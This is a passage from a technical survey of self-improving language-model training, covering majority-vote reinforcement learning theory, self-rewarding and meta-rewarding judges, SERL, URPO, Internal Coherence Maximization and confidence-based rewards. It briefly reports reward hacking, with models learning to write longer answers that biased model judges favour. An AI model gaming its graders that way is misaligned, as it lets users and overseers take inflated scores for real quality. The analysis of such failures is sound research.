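The fraction inside the brackets is the average number of samples needed to get the answer, which is five if the answer's probability is 0.2 and a million if it is one in a million. A few prompts with very unlikely answers can dominate the average across prompts. If the probability is 0.5 for 99 prompts and one in a million for one more, $C$ is about 10,000.

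Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound for any method that only samples from the starting model and reads off the probabilities. For the hardest class of models $\Pi$, such a method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\varepsilon)\big)}$$

samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to this bound. This puts a price on the condition that good answers must already have some probability: the rarer they are, the more samples the model needs to find them.

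Reinforcement learning can sometimes do better, because it samples from the model as it changes and can deliberately try unusual answers. The proof assumes that the class of models has extra structure, so that what the model learns from one answer carries over to others. Even then, exploration only makes it easier to find the model's most likely answer, which may still be wrong.

The theory assumes that a model's most likely answer is a good one, which is only partly true of real models. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption on seven models and six tasks by taking the most probable of 50 samples. This often, but not always, beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. Long answers also make the coverage condition harder to meet. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 23,000. An extended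 version of the theory relaxes the condition by accepting answers nearly as probable as the best one. Majority voting avoids much of the difficulty by comparing only final answers, which combines the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same result.

### Where majority voting leads

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to a model over many rounds. Take a single problem, and let $p$ be the total probability of all texts that end in the majority answer. Those texts get reward 1 and all others get 0. Under the KL-regularised objective of RLHF, the best model again multiplies each text's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$, so texts with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the others keep a factor of 1. For the probabilities to sum to one,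 $Z$ must equal $p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p$, and the new probability of the majority answer is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the majority answer divided by the probability of everything else:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and $p=0.40$, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three rounds, so the probability rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93.

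$p$ keeps rising because each round uses the previous round's updated model as its reference. If the reference were always the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF, every round would have the same optimum and $p$ would never pass 0.64.

An actual training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. The convergence theorem therefore makes two assumptions:

1. The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
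2. Every step makes progress. The proof needs this in a strong form, in which each step covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance, because $p$ could otherwise rise for ever and still level off below 1.

Under these assumptions $p$ converges to 1. If each step covers exactly the fraction $\eta$, the remaining probability $1-p$ ends up shrinking by a factor close to

$$1-\eta\,\big(1-e^{-1/\beta}\big)$$

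per step. For full steps this is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when $\beta=1$. For steps that cover a tenth of the distance it is about 0.94. In the limit, the texts that lead to the first majority answer keep their relative probabilities and every other answer disappears.

Whether the majority answer is correct plays no part in the proof. Consider 100 problems. On 60 of them the majority answer is right and has probability 0.4. On the other 40 the majority answer is wrong and the right answer has probability 0.2. Average accuracy at the start is

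$$0.60\times 0.4+0.40\times 0.2=32\%.$$

After convergence the model always solves the 60 problems and never solves the 40, so its benchmark accuracy rises 28 points to 60%. But before training, eight attempts per problem would have produced at least one right answer on about 92 of the 100 problems. After training, the model can solve only 60, no matter how many attempts it makes.

With these probabilities, training raises average accuracy only if the majority answer is right on more than 25 of the 100 problems, and lowers it if the number is below 25. The starting model would have scored the same final 60% by majority vote with a large number of samples. On the problems it trains on, the model in this theory learns to give in one attempt the answer it could already have found by voting.

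He and colleagues checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Their ordinary runs use only eight samples, which makes the first assumption much weaker. With eight samples, an answer with probability 0.4 gets fewer votes than one with probability 0.2 about 16% of the time, and ties with it another 14%. Such a reversal can help training when the majority answer is wrong and harm it when that answer is right. Those runs also leave out the KL term, so the formula's $\beta$ does not determine how fast they progress.

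The theorem also treats each problem separately, but in a real model all problems share the same weights. In small tests with a related confidence reward, He and colleagues trained on single problems where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, and the model began to solve two other problems it had previously failed. Sharing weights can also do harm. When they reused one set of votes for 1,024 updates, the majority-vote reward reached its maximum while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. The theorem explains neither result. For rewards based on confidence instead of votes, He and colleagues only sketch a proof, which doesn't cover every such reward.

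### How fast a loop improves and where it stops

In *Mind the Gap*, self-improvement levelled off after a few rounds. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole path with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about answers it writes directly, and $U_v$ its average uncertainty about answers it selects after checking several. Uncertainty here means the negative log probability of an answer, so lower values count as better. The difference $G=U_s-U_v$ drives both:

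$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-a\,(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-c\,(kG-b).$$

Time $t$ counts training epochs, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ are constants, with $a>c$ because the solver improves faster than the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $dG/dt=-(a-c)(kG-b)$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially from its initial value $G_0$ to $G_\infty=b/k$, and the solver's uncertainty follows

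$$U_s(t)=U_s(\infty)+\frac{a}{a-c}\,(G_0-G_\infty)\,e^{-k(a-c)t}.$$

The total improvement is the factor in front of the exponential. Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, the gap closes completely, and $a$ is four times $c$. The solver then improves by $\tfrac{4}{3}\times 0.4\approx 0.53$, and both finish at about 0.47. The solver finishes better than the verifier started because the verifier also improves during training. Progress slows over time, so going from 90% to 99% of the total improvement takes as long as reaching the first 90%. The equations can represent outside data as a boost to the verifier.

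Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of self-training. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the fits explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73% to 89% on grade-school problems. This is modest support for the law, since many other curves that flatten out would also fit a smooth decline over ten epochs. Sun and colleagues assumed the form of the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and did not derive it from how networks learn.

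The equations also assume constant coefficients, which does not hold in real training. In models with one billion parameters, the fitted value of $a$ was 146 after basic fine-tuning and 16 after full post-training. More seriously, the equations describe confidence rather than accuracy. A model that grows surer of wrong answers also becomes less uncertain, which would count as progress under the law. The law's curves can level off but cannot reverse direction, so it cannot represent a run in which accuracy first rises and then falls.

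### Noise and bias in the model's judgments

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, asks when a single training step raises a model's true performance. Let $g$ be the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises performance fastest. A self-improving model cannot observe $g$ and follows an estimate instead:

$$\hat g=\rho\,g+\xi_G+\xi_V+\text{bias}.$$

The coefficient $\rho$ measures how well the model's judgments line up with true performance. The two $\xi$ terms are random noise from generating answers and from verifying them, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_V^2$. If the bias is negligible and the noise terms are uncorrelated with each other and with $g$, a step of size $\eta$ changes performance by an expected amount of at least about

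$$\eta\rho\,\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{\eta^2L}{2}\left(\rho^2\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma_G^2+\sigma_V^2\right),$$

where $L$ limits how sharply performance curves as the weights change. The first term is progress, and the second is the cost of overshooting and noise. The result is positive if

$$\rho>\frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2+\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right),$$

where each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\lVert g\rVert^2$ divided by the variance of that noise.

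When $\rho=1$, $\eta L=0.1$ and both ratios are 0.1 (each kind of noise has ten times the power of the signal), the right-hand side is 1.05 and the condition fails. Replacing the model's own verdicts with a noiseless check, such as running the code, lowers the right-hand side to 0.55, and the condition holds. Chojecki uses this to argue that a model that only asks itself whether its answer is correct tends to stall because its verification is as noisy as its generation.

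The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still improve. In the example, halving the step size also satisfies the condition, because the right-hand side becomes 0.53. If $\rho$ is positive and there is no bias, small enough steps produce an expected gain, and noise only slows the improvement.

Bias is different, and self-judgment makes it hard to justify leaving it out. With the bias term restored, the first part of the expected change becomes

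$$\eta\,\big(\rho\,\lVert g\rVert^2+g\cdot\text{bias}\big).$$

If the bias points far enough against $g$, this is negative for every step size. That happens on the 40 lost problems in the majority-vote example, where drawing more samples removes noise from the vote and so makes the model reward the wrong answer more reliably.

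## Experiments in which a model grades its own open-ended answers

Summaries, stories and advice have no answer key, so self-grading could save a great deal of human work. It is also riskier for these tasks, because no program can show that a biased grade is wrong.

### From human judges to model judges

Developers first had models judge answers by standards that people set. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then compares pairs of answers using similar principles. Its choices train a reward model, which supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. The principles replaced human labels for harmlessness, but people still labelled helpfulness.

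In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues compared human and model labels on quality and price. They trained models on preferences from people and from an off-the-shelf language model, with roughly equal results, as Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. In an early case of self-grading, they also beat their supervised baseline when the judge was the same checkpoint that training started from. This judge was frozen during training, so training could not distort it.

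Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, does without a judge. It assumes that the answer in a fine-tuning dataset is always better than the model's own, and trains on the pair with the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_{\text{data}})-\log\rho(y_{\text{own}})]\big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the same ratio as in DPO, with the model from the previous round as the reference. In each round the model writes new answers, which become the losers. SPIN removes preference labels but needs a written answer for every prompt. It also stops improving the model once the model's answers look like those in the dataset.

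Another weakness of the loss is that it depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can lower it while making both answers less probable, as long as the probability of the model's own answer falls faster. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*. Their extension of SPIN, TPAW, multiplies the first term by six whenever the dataset's answer has become less probable than under the reference. It also uses the last three checkpoints as references instead of one, and gives more weight to whichever comparison separates the two answers worst.

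On six standard benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 64.9 in SPIN's best round and 66.1 in TPAW's. On six harder ones, the averages were 17.7, 19.7 and 20.8. These tests have answer keys, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, while the training data was general conversation. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and ordinary DPO on outside preferences did better than TPAW on the standard set and worse on the harder one. The training data came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated by ChatGPT, although Li, Zhou and colleagues describe its answers as human-written. TPAW therefore trained the models to imitate another model more closely.

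### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, made the model its own judge and let the judge change during training. They started from Llama 2 70B, a base model, and took two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The first set had 3,200 prompts with good answers. The second had 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had ranked them. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. The next round went as follows:

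1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that Meta had post-trained with human feedback, wrote new prompts.
2. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 scored every answer three times, giving up to one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The average was the reward.
4. The answer with the highest score became the preferred one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. Prompts where these scores were equal dropped out.
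5. DPO trained M1 on 3,964 such pairs to produce M2.

M2 then went through the same steps and supplied 6,942 pairs to train M3. The paper's three "iterations" include the supervised stage, so DPO ran only twice. Training also involved outside supervision, because Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints on 253 prompts to determine when to stop each run.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. M1 won 9.94% of the comparisons, M2 15.38% and M3 20.44%. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same base model with more than a million human annotations, won 13.87%. It is the closest supervised counterpart here, although its training differed in many other ways.

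Answers also grew much longer, from an average of 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3. Model judges tend to favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues give only the raw win rate, so we can't tell how much of its rise came from length. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred later models more often. That makes it less likely that the gain comes only from GPT-4's biases as a judge, but people can also mistake length for quality.

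The model seemed to become a better judge too. Yuan and colleagues measured how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people did. Agreement was 65.1% after fine-tuning on the ordinary prompts and answers alone, 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the judging examples, which the researchers had filtered with human rankings. The three-point gain from self-training, between M1 and M3, is less certain because the test's 541 answers make roughly 500 pairs, which gives each percentage a standard error of nearly two points. People wrote those answers, so the test doesn't measure how well the model judged its own.

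The human-written judging prompt mattered more than self-training. When the researchers replaced their rubric with an earlier one that also had five levels, agreement for the model without judging examples fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

The model lost a little of its other abilities as it trained on answers it had written and graded itself. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on hard science questions, from 35.5% to 31.9% on trivia, from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 85.0% to 83.3% on common sense. It stayed at 69% on a broad knowledge test. Yuan and colleagues consider these results roughly stable and compare the declines to the "alignment tax" of RLHF.

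### Training the judge as well

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that self-rewarding soon levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They had the model act as a "meta-judge" of its own judgments, as well as answering and judging. It wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, they took the answer whose scores varied most, and the model compared pairs of its judgments of that answer. The judgments it rated best and worst became a preference pair for training it to judge. They trained the model with DPO on preference pairs of both answers and judgments in the first two rounds, and on pairs of answers alone in the last two.

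The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and first trained it on the judging examples of Yuan and colleagues. To stop answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest answer with a near-highest score as the preferred one and the longest answer with a near-lowest score as the rejected one. If scores run from 3.0 to 4.5 and "near" means within 40% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest that scores at least 3.9, and the rejected answer is the longest that scores at most 3.6.

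By this time AlpacaEval also had a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate, based on the judge's choices, of how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference answers. After four rounds, this rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule but no judge training reached 35.5%. A similar method using an outside reward model, trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8%, so on this measure training on the model's own judgments worked as well as training on outside ones. Judge training made less difference on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult questions. The score was 29.1% with it and 27.3% without it, each with an uncertainty of about two points either way.

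The judge itself probably did not improve much. On 170 pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 56.0% to 57.4% over the four rounds. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the gain did not last. The meta-judge became badly biased. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% of the time after one round. When two judgments gave the same score, it increasingly chose whichever came first. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good answers from excellent ones. Nothing inside the loop corrected a bias that the judge and the meta-judge shared.

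*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces scores with comparisons, which models tend to make more reliably. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and compares each of the six pairs four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is its share of wins. Only pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 20% count, and each win is weighted by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-word answer that beats a 100-word answer therefore gets 0.91 of a win, while a 130-word answer would get nothing. Each comparison also receives a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. GRPO then trains the model on both the answers and the comparisons.

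Within a few dozen training steps, SERL raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, from 52.4% to 59.9%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 62.2%. Removing the reward for judging lowered SERL's result to 54.5%, and removing the swapped order lowered it to 54.0%. Judge training thus seems to help here, but its reward only measures whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other, so a bias that affects all 24 comparisons in the same way would still receive the full reward.

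Unlike earlier methods, SERL uses no human-derived judging examples. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for instance, adds 2,000 of them before self-training starts. When Ou and colleagues ran the older methods on Qwen3-8B without their human-derived seed data, self-rewarding ended at 51.3%, slightly below the starting model, and meta-rewarding reached 54.7%. The seed data may have been essential to the original results, or the older methods may have less to offer a stronger starting model, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

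By contrast, *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps outside supervision of the judge. The model trains on three kinds of data at once: mathematics and coding problems that a program checks, sets of answers with a known preference order, and open-ended prompts. For each open-ended prompt, it writes eight answers, scores them together, and uses the scores as rewards. For answers with a known order, its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs.

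This design allows a fair comparison, because Lu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on the same preference data and used it to train an otherwise similar model. The results on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

| Starting model | Start | Separate reward model | Self-grading (URPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 14.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
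| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.8 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning data | 28.7 | 36.2 | 41.5 |

In the first row, the supervised gain was only 0.6 points, too small for the share recovered to be meaningful. With 805 prompts, a score near 42 also has a standard error of about 1.7 points. But self-grading scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher in all four rows, which is harder to attribute to chance.

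URPO's judge still needed outside preference data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the untrained base model scored 57.2. Training without preference data raised this only to 62.4, while mixtures that included preference data scored around 85. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model's own rewards are not enough to build a reliable judge. They also describe the judge as self-taught, citing a score of 85.15 against 83.55 for the separate reward model. However, the run that scored 85.15 had no open-ended prompts, so the model never graded its own open-ended answers during that run, and its lead more likely came from practice on mathematics and code.

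### How length and the choice of judge affect the scores

Most of the evidence so far comes from stronger models judging the final answers. A method can therefore use no outside judgments in training but still depend on them to show that it works. Self-training needs an outside test, but the outside judge may have the same biases as the judge used in training. If both favour long answers, the model learns to write longer answers and gets higher test scores for them.

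The table compares raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Method and starting model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% → 20.4% | not given | 1,092 → 2,552 |
| Self-rewarding with length rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% → 35.4% | 22.9% → 35.5% | 1,899 → 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% → 39.5% | 22.9% → 39.4% | 1,899 → 2,003 |
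| SERL, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% → 69.9% | 52.4% → 59.9% | 3,100 → 3,017 |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the raw and length-controlled win rates agree, so longer answers can't account for most of the gain. Wu and colleagues varied the length rule in the last round of self-rewarding. Without the rule, the model wrote its longest answers and had its highest raw win rate, 36.1%, with a length-controlled rate of 34.7%. With a strict version of the rule, answers were 12% shorter and the raw rate fell to 32.0%, but the length-controlled rate rose to 35.8%.

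SERL's raw gain was 14.8 points and its length-controlled gain was 7.5, even though average length fell slightly. The adjustment uses the difference in length on each prompt, which an overall average can hide. The length-controlled figure is the safer estimate. In SERL's other two tests, summarisation and story writing, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's output to the original's in 62.8% and 61.5% of cases, with ties counted as half. These scores are not adjusted for length, and the outputs had become 12% and 21% longer. When the researchers switched off the length rule during summarisation training, summaries grew from around 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few dozen steps.

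One of SERL's comparisons with human supervision shows how misleading a judge's preferences can be. Ou and colleagues used GRPO to train a second model, rewarding summaries for their overlap with human-written ones, and SERL beat it 99.2% of the time. They attribute this to poor human summaries or reward hacking. But the second model's summaries averaged 248 characters and SERL's 1,190. The human summaries in this dataset of news articles are short, so the second model had learned to write short summaries too. GPT-4o evidently favored longer ones, but a reader in a hurry might prefer the short ones.

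Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. On AlpacaEval, the reference answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the judge is usually a GPT-4 model, so this preference should lower every other model's win rate. It would matter more if training moved a model's answers towards GPT-4's style, because the score would rise without the answers becoming more useful. That could happen even if GPT-4 wasn't used in training, since models learn from much of the same text, including one another's output. None of these experiments measures the effect separately.

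Ou and colleagues repeated their summarisation test with GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o as the judge and got very similar verdicts. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, but both judges come from the same company and could easily share biases. A judge from another developer would have been a stronger check, and human raters would have been better still. Among the self-rewarding, meta-rewarding, SERL and URPO studies, only the self-rewarding study had people compare the trained models' answers. The researchers did this themselves, on 50 prompts.

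### Internal Coherence Maximization

A base model can also label answers before any other post-training, and those labels can then train a reward model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a way to do this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that predict one another. Each item is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the model has to label it true or false. A full set of labels $D$ gets the score

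$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal I(D).$$

The sum measures how confidently the model predicts each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains the claim $x_i$ and all the other labelled claims. $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $\mathcal I(D)$, the model could often get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

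Suppose the claims compare lying with honesty, and cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless fits one idea of harmlessness, so those labels support each other, while labelling honesty and cheating as more harmless does not. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it so that it can recover from early mistakes. It accepts score-lowering changes less often as the search goes on.

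Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and on outside labels, and compared their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Source of outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school mathematics | Answer key and model-checked steps | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
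| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | One person per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | Bloggers' own information | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to open-ended answers. The test standard was the majority view of four people, while each training example had only one person's label, so ICM predicted the group's opinion better than single human opinions did. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time on the blog task, making it a rare example of self-supervision in an area that people judge poorly.

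The researchers then tried ICM on a commercial scale. They had the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In an earlier version of the experiment, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with ICM beat its human-supervised counterpart.

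This comes closer to a true supervised counterpart than most tests of self-grading do. But a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the Sonnet assistants, and a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model judged the earlier pair. Both evaluators came from the same family as the models they judged and could favor the same kinds of answers as the base model. They are therefore poorly suited to detecting flaws in Claude's own standard of helpfulness, though that standard may be excellent.

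ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. A developer with unusual requirements would still have to specify them.

### Later tests of Internal Coherence Maximization

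Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments with four open models. On everyday questions of right and wrong, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time in every model, and training on them worked about as well as training on human labels. Mistral 7B's score rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which outcome is more pleasant. The human labels record what crowdworkers and Reddit users believed, and the web text that models learn from is full of such opinions. The results therefore show that ICM can recover popular moral views, and it would presumably recover popular errors too.

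Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got worse results with the method in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They ran the published code on the Alpaca data with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%, below chance, before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy peaked near 65% and fell to 60%. Other researchers told the team of similar problems. A developer without true labels could not tell when accuracy peaked, and so could not stop the algorithm there.

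They also found that much simpler methods achieve nearly the same results. A few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the accuracy gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones, probably because examples show the model what the task is. The best simple method labels a set of examples, removes contradictions and uses the results as examples when labelling the next set. Fine-tuning on its labels recovered 91–99% of the gain from true labels. These percentages are high partly because the starting scores were low. The prompts in the original experiments ended with a stray space, which made Llama predict a number and lowered its accuracy before training.

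The TruthfulQA comparison has a more serious flaw because ICM used the answer key. Its consistency rule for that dataset required answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. If the model correctly labelled one of four wrong answers to a question, the rule effectively required it to label the other three as wrong too. The TruthfulQA row in the table above therefore reflects outside supervision.

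The model's own labels also appear to match true labels only when there are few examples. Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task in these three benchmarks. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 for Alpaca and the mathematics task, accuracy with true labels rose by around 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not run ICM at that size because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. A small set of labels may mainly draw out abilities the model already has, which its own labels can do almost as well, while a large set of true labels may also add new knowledge.

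All these datasets are also convenient because the quality the researchers want is the most obvious pattern in the data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without this advantage. In one, a character in the prompt agrees with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. In another, political statements vary in both accuracy and political leaning. They tested several methods, using the cheaper repeated-labelling method in place of ICM, and none was reliable. Most methods sorted the political statements by leaning even when the prompt specified factual accuracy.

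Accuracy also fell when almost all the training examples had the same true label, as they would in a search for rare malicious code, and when some of the questions had no right answer. Combining several methods, or adding true labels for an easier task, helped only partly. Real preference data has obvious patterns, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, and a model that labels the data by the most obvious one will produce labels that are fully consistent with one another but wrong.

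## Experiments that reward agreement or confidence in place of correct answers

Mathematics and logic problems have definite answers, so researchers can train a model without the answer key and then use the key to measure what it learned. They can also easily train a second model with the key for comparison. Most of these experiments replace the key during training with an intrinsic reward, which a program computes from the model's own answers or probabilities.

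### Scoring answers by vote and by confidence

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses a majority-vote reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most frequent final answer, $\hat a$, as the label. An answer $a_i$ then gets the reward

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers. Here is how the vote would score a set of eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 36:

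| Final answer | Times given | Vote reward | Advantage | Reward with key | Advantage with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 36 (correct) | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| 18, 27, 30, 54, 60 | 1 each | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

The vote picks the wrong label, but five of the eight rewards are still correct, because the scattered wrong answers would get a 0 under the right label too. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote initially found the right label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, training makes only the wrong answer, 42, more probable, and it penalises the correct answer as heavily as the scattered wrong ones.

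Sampling more answers reduces the noise in a majority vote, but not a bias towards a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that a developer generally can't detect this bias without outside supervision. Their method therefore only makes training more cautious where the vote is unreliable. The method matched or beat the strongest earlier test-time reinforcement learning method in 24 of 30 tests.

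Other methods reward confidence and ignore the final answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses a measure called self-certainty. Let $p_i(j)$ be the probability the model gives to vocabulary token $j$ at position $i$, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ the length of the answer. The reward is

$$r_{\text{certainty}}=-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_i(j)\big),$$

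the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's predictions. A related method, EM-RL, uses negative entropy:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_i(j)\log p_i(j).$$

With a vocabulary of only two tokens, an even split at one position gives a self-certainty of 0 and a negative entropy of −0.69. A 90–10 split gives 0.51 and −0.33, and a 99–1 split gives 1.61 and −0.06. Negative entropy can never exceed zero, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit. The entropy reward also favours short answers, because it is a sum over tokens and every extra uncertain token lowers it, whereas self-certainty is an average over tokens.

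### Early gains and their supervised counterparts

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 competition problems with three different rewards. The percentages below cover two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

| Test | Start | Answer key | Vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
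| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

On MATH-500, rewarding agreement with the majority answer recovered all of the gain from training with an answer key, and on GSM8K it recovered 96%. Rewarding self-certainty, the model's confidence in its own output, recovered 74% and 78%. It did better than the answer key on programming, which was not part of the training for any of the models. Zhao and colleagues link this to a tendency to reason at length before writing code.

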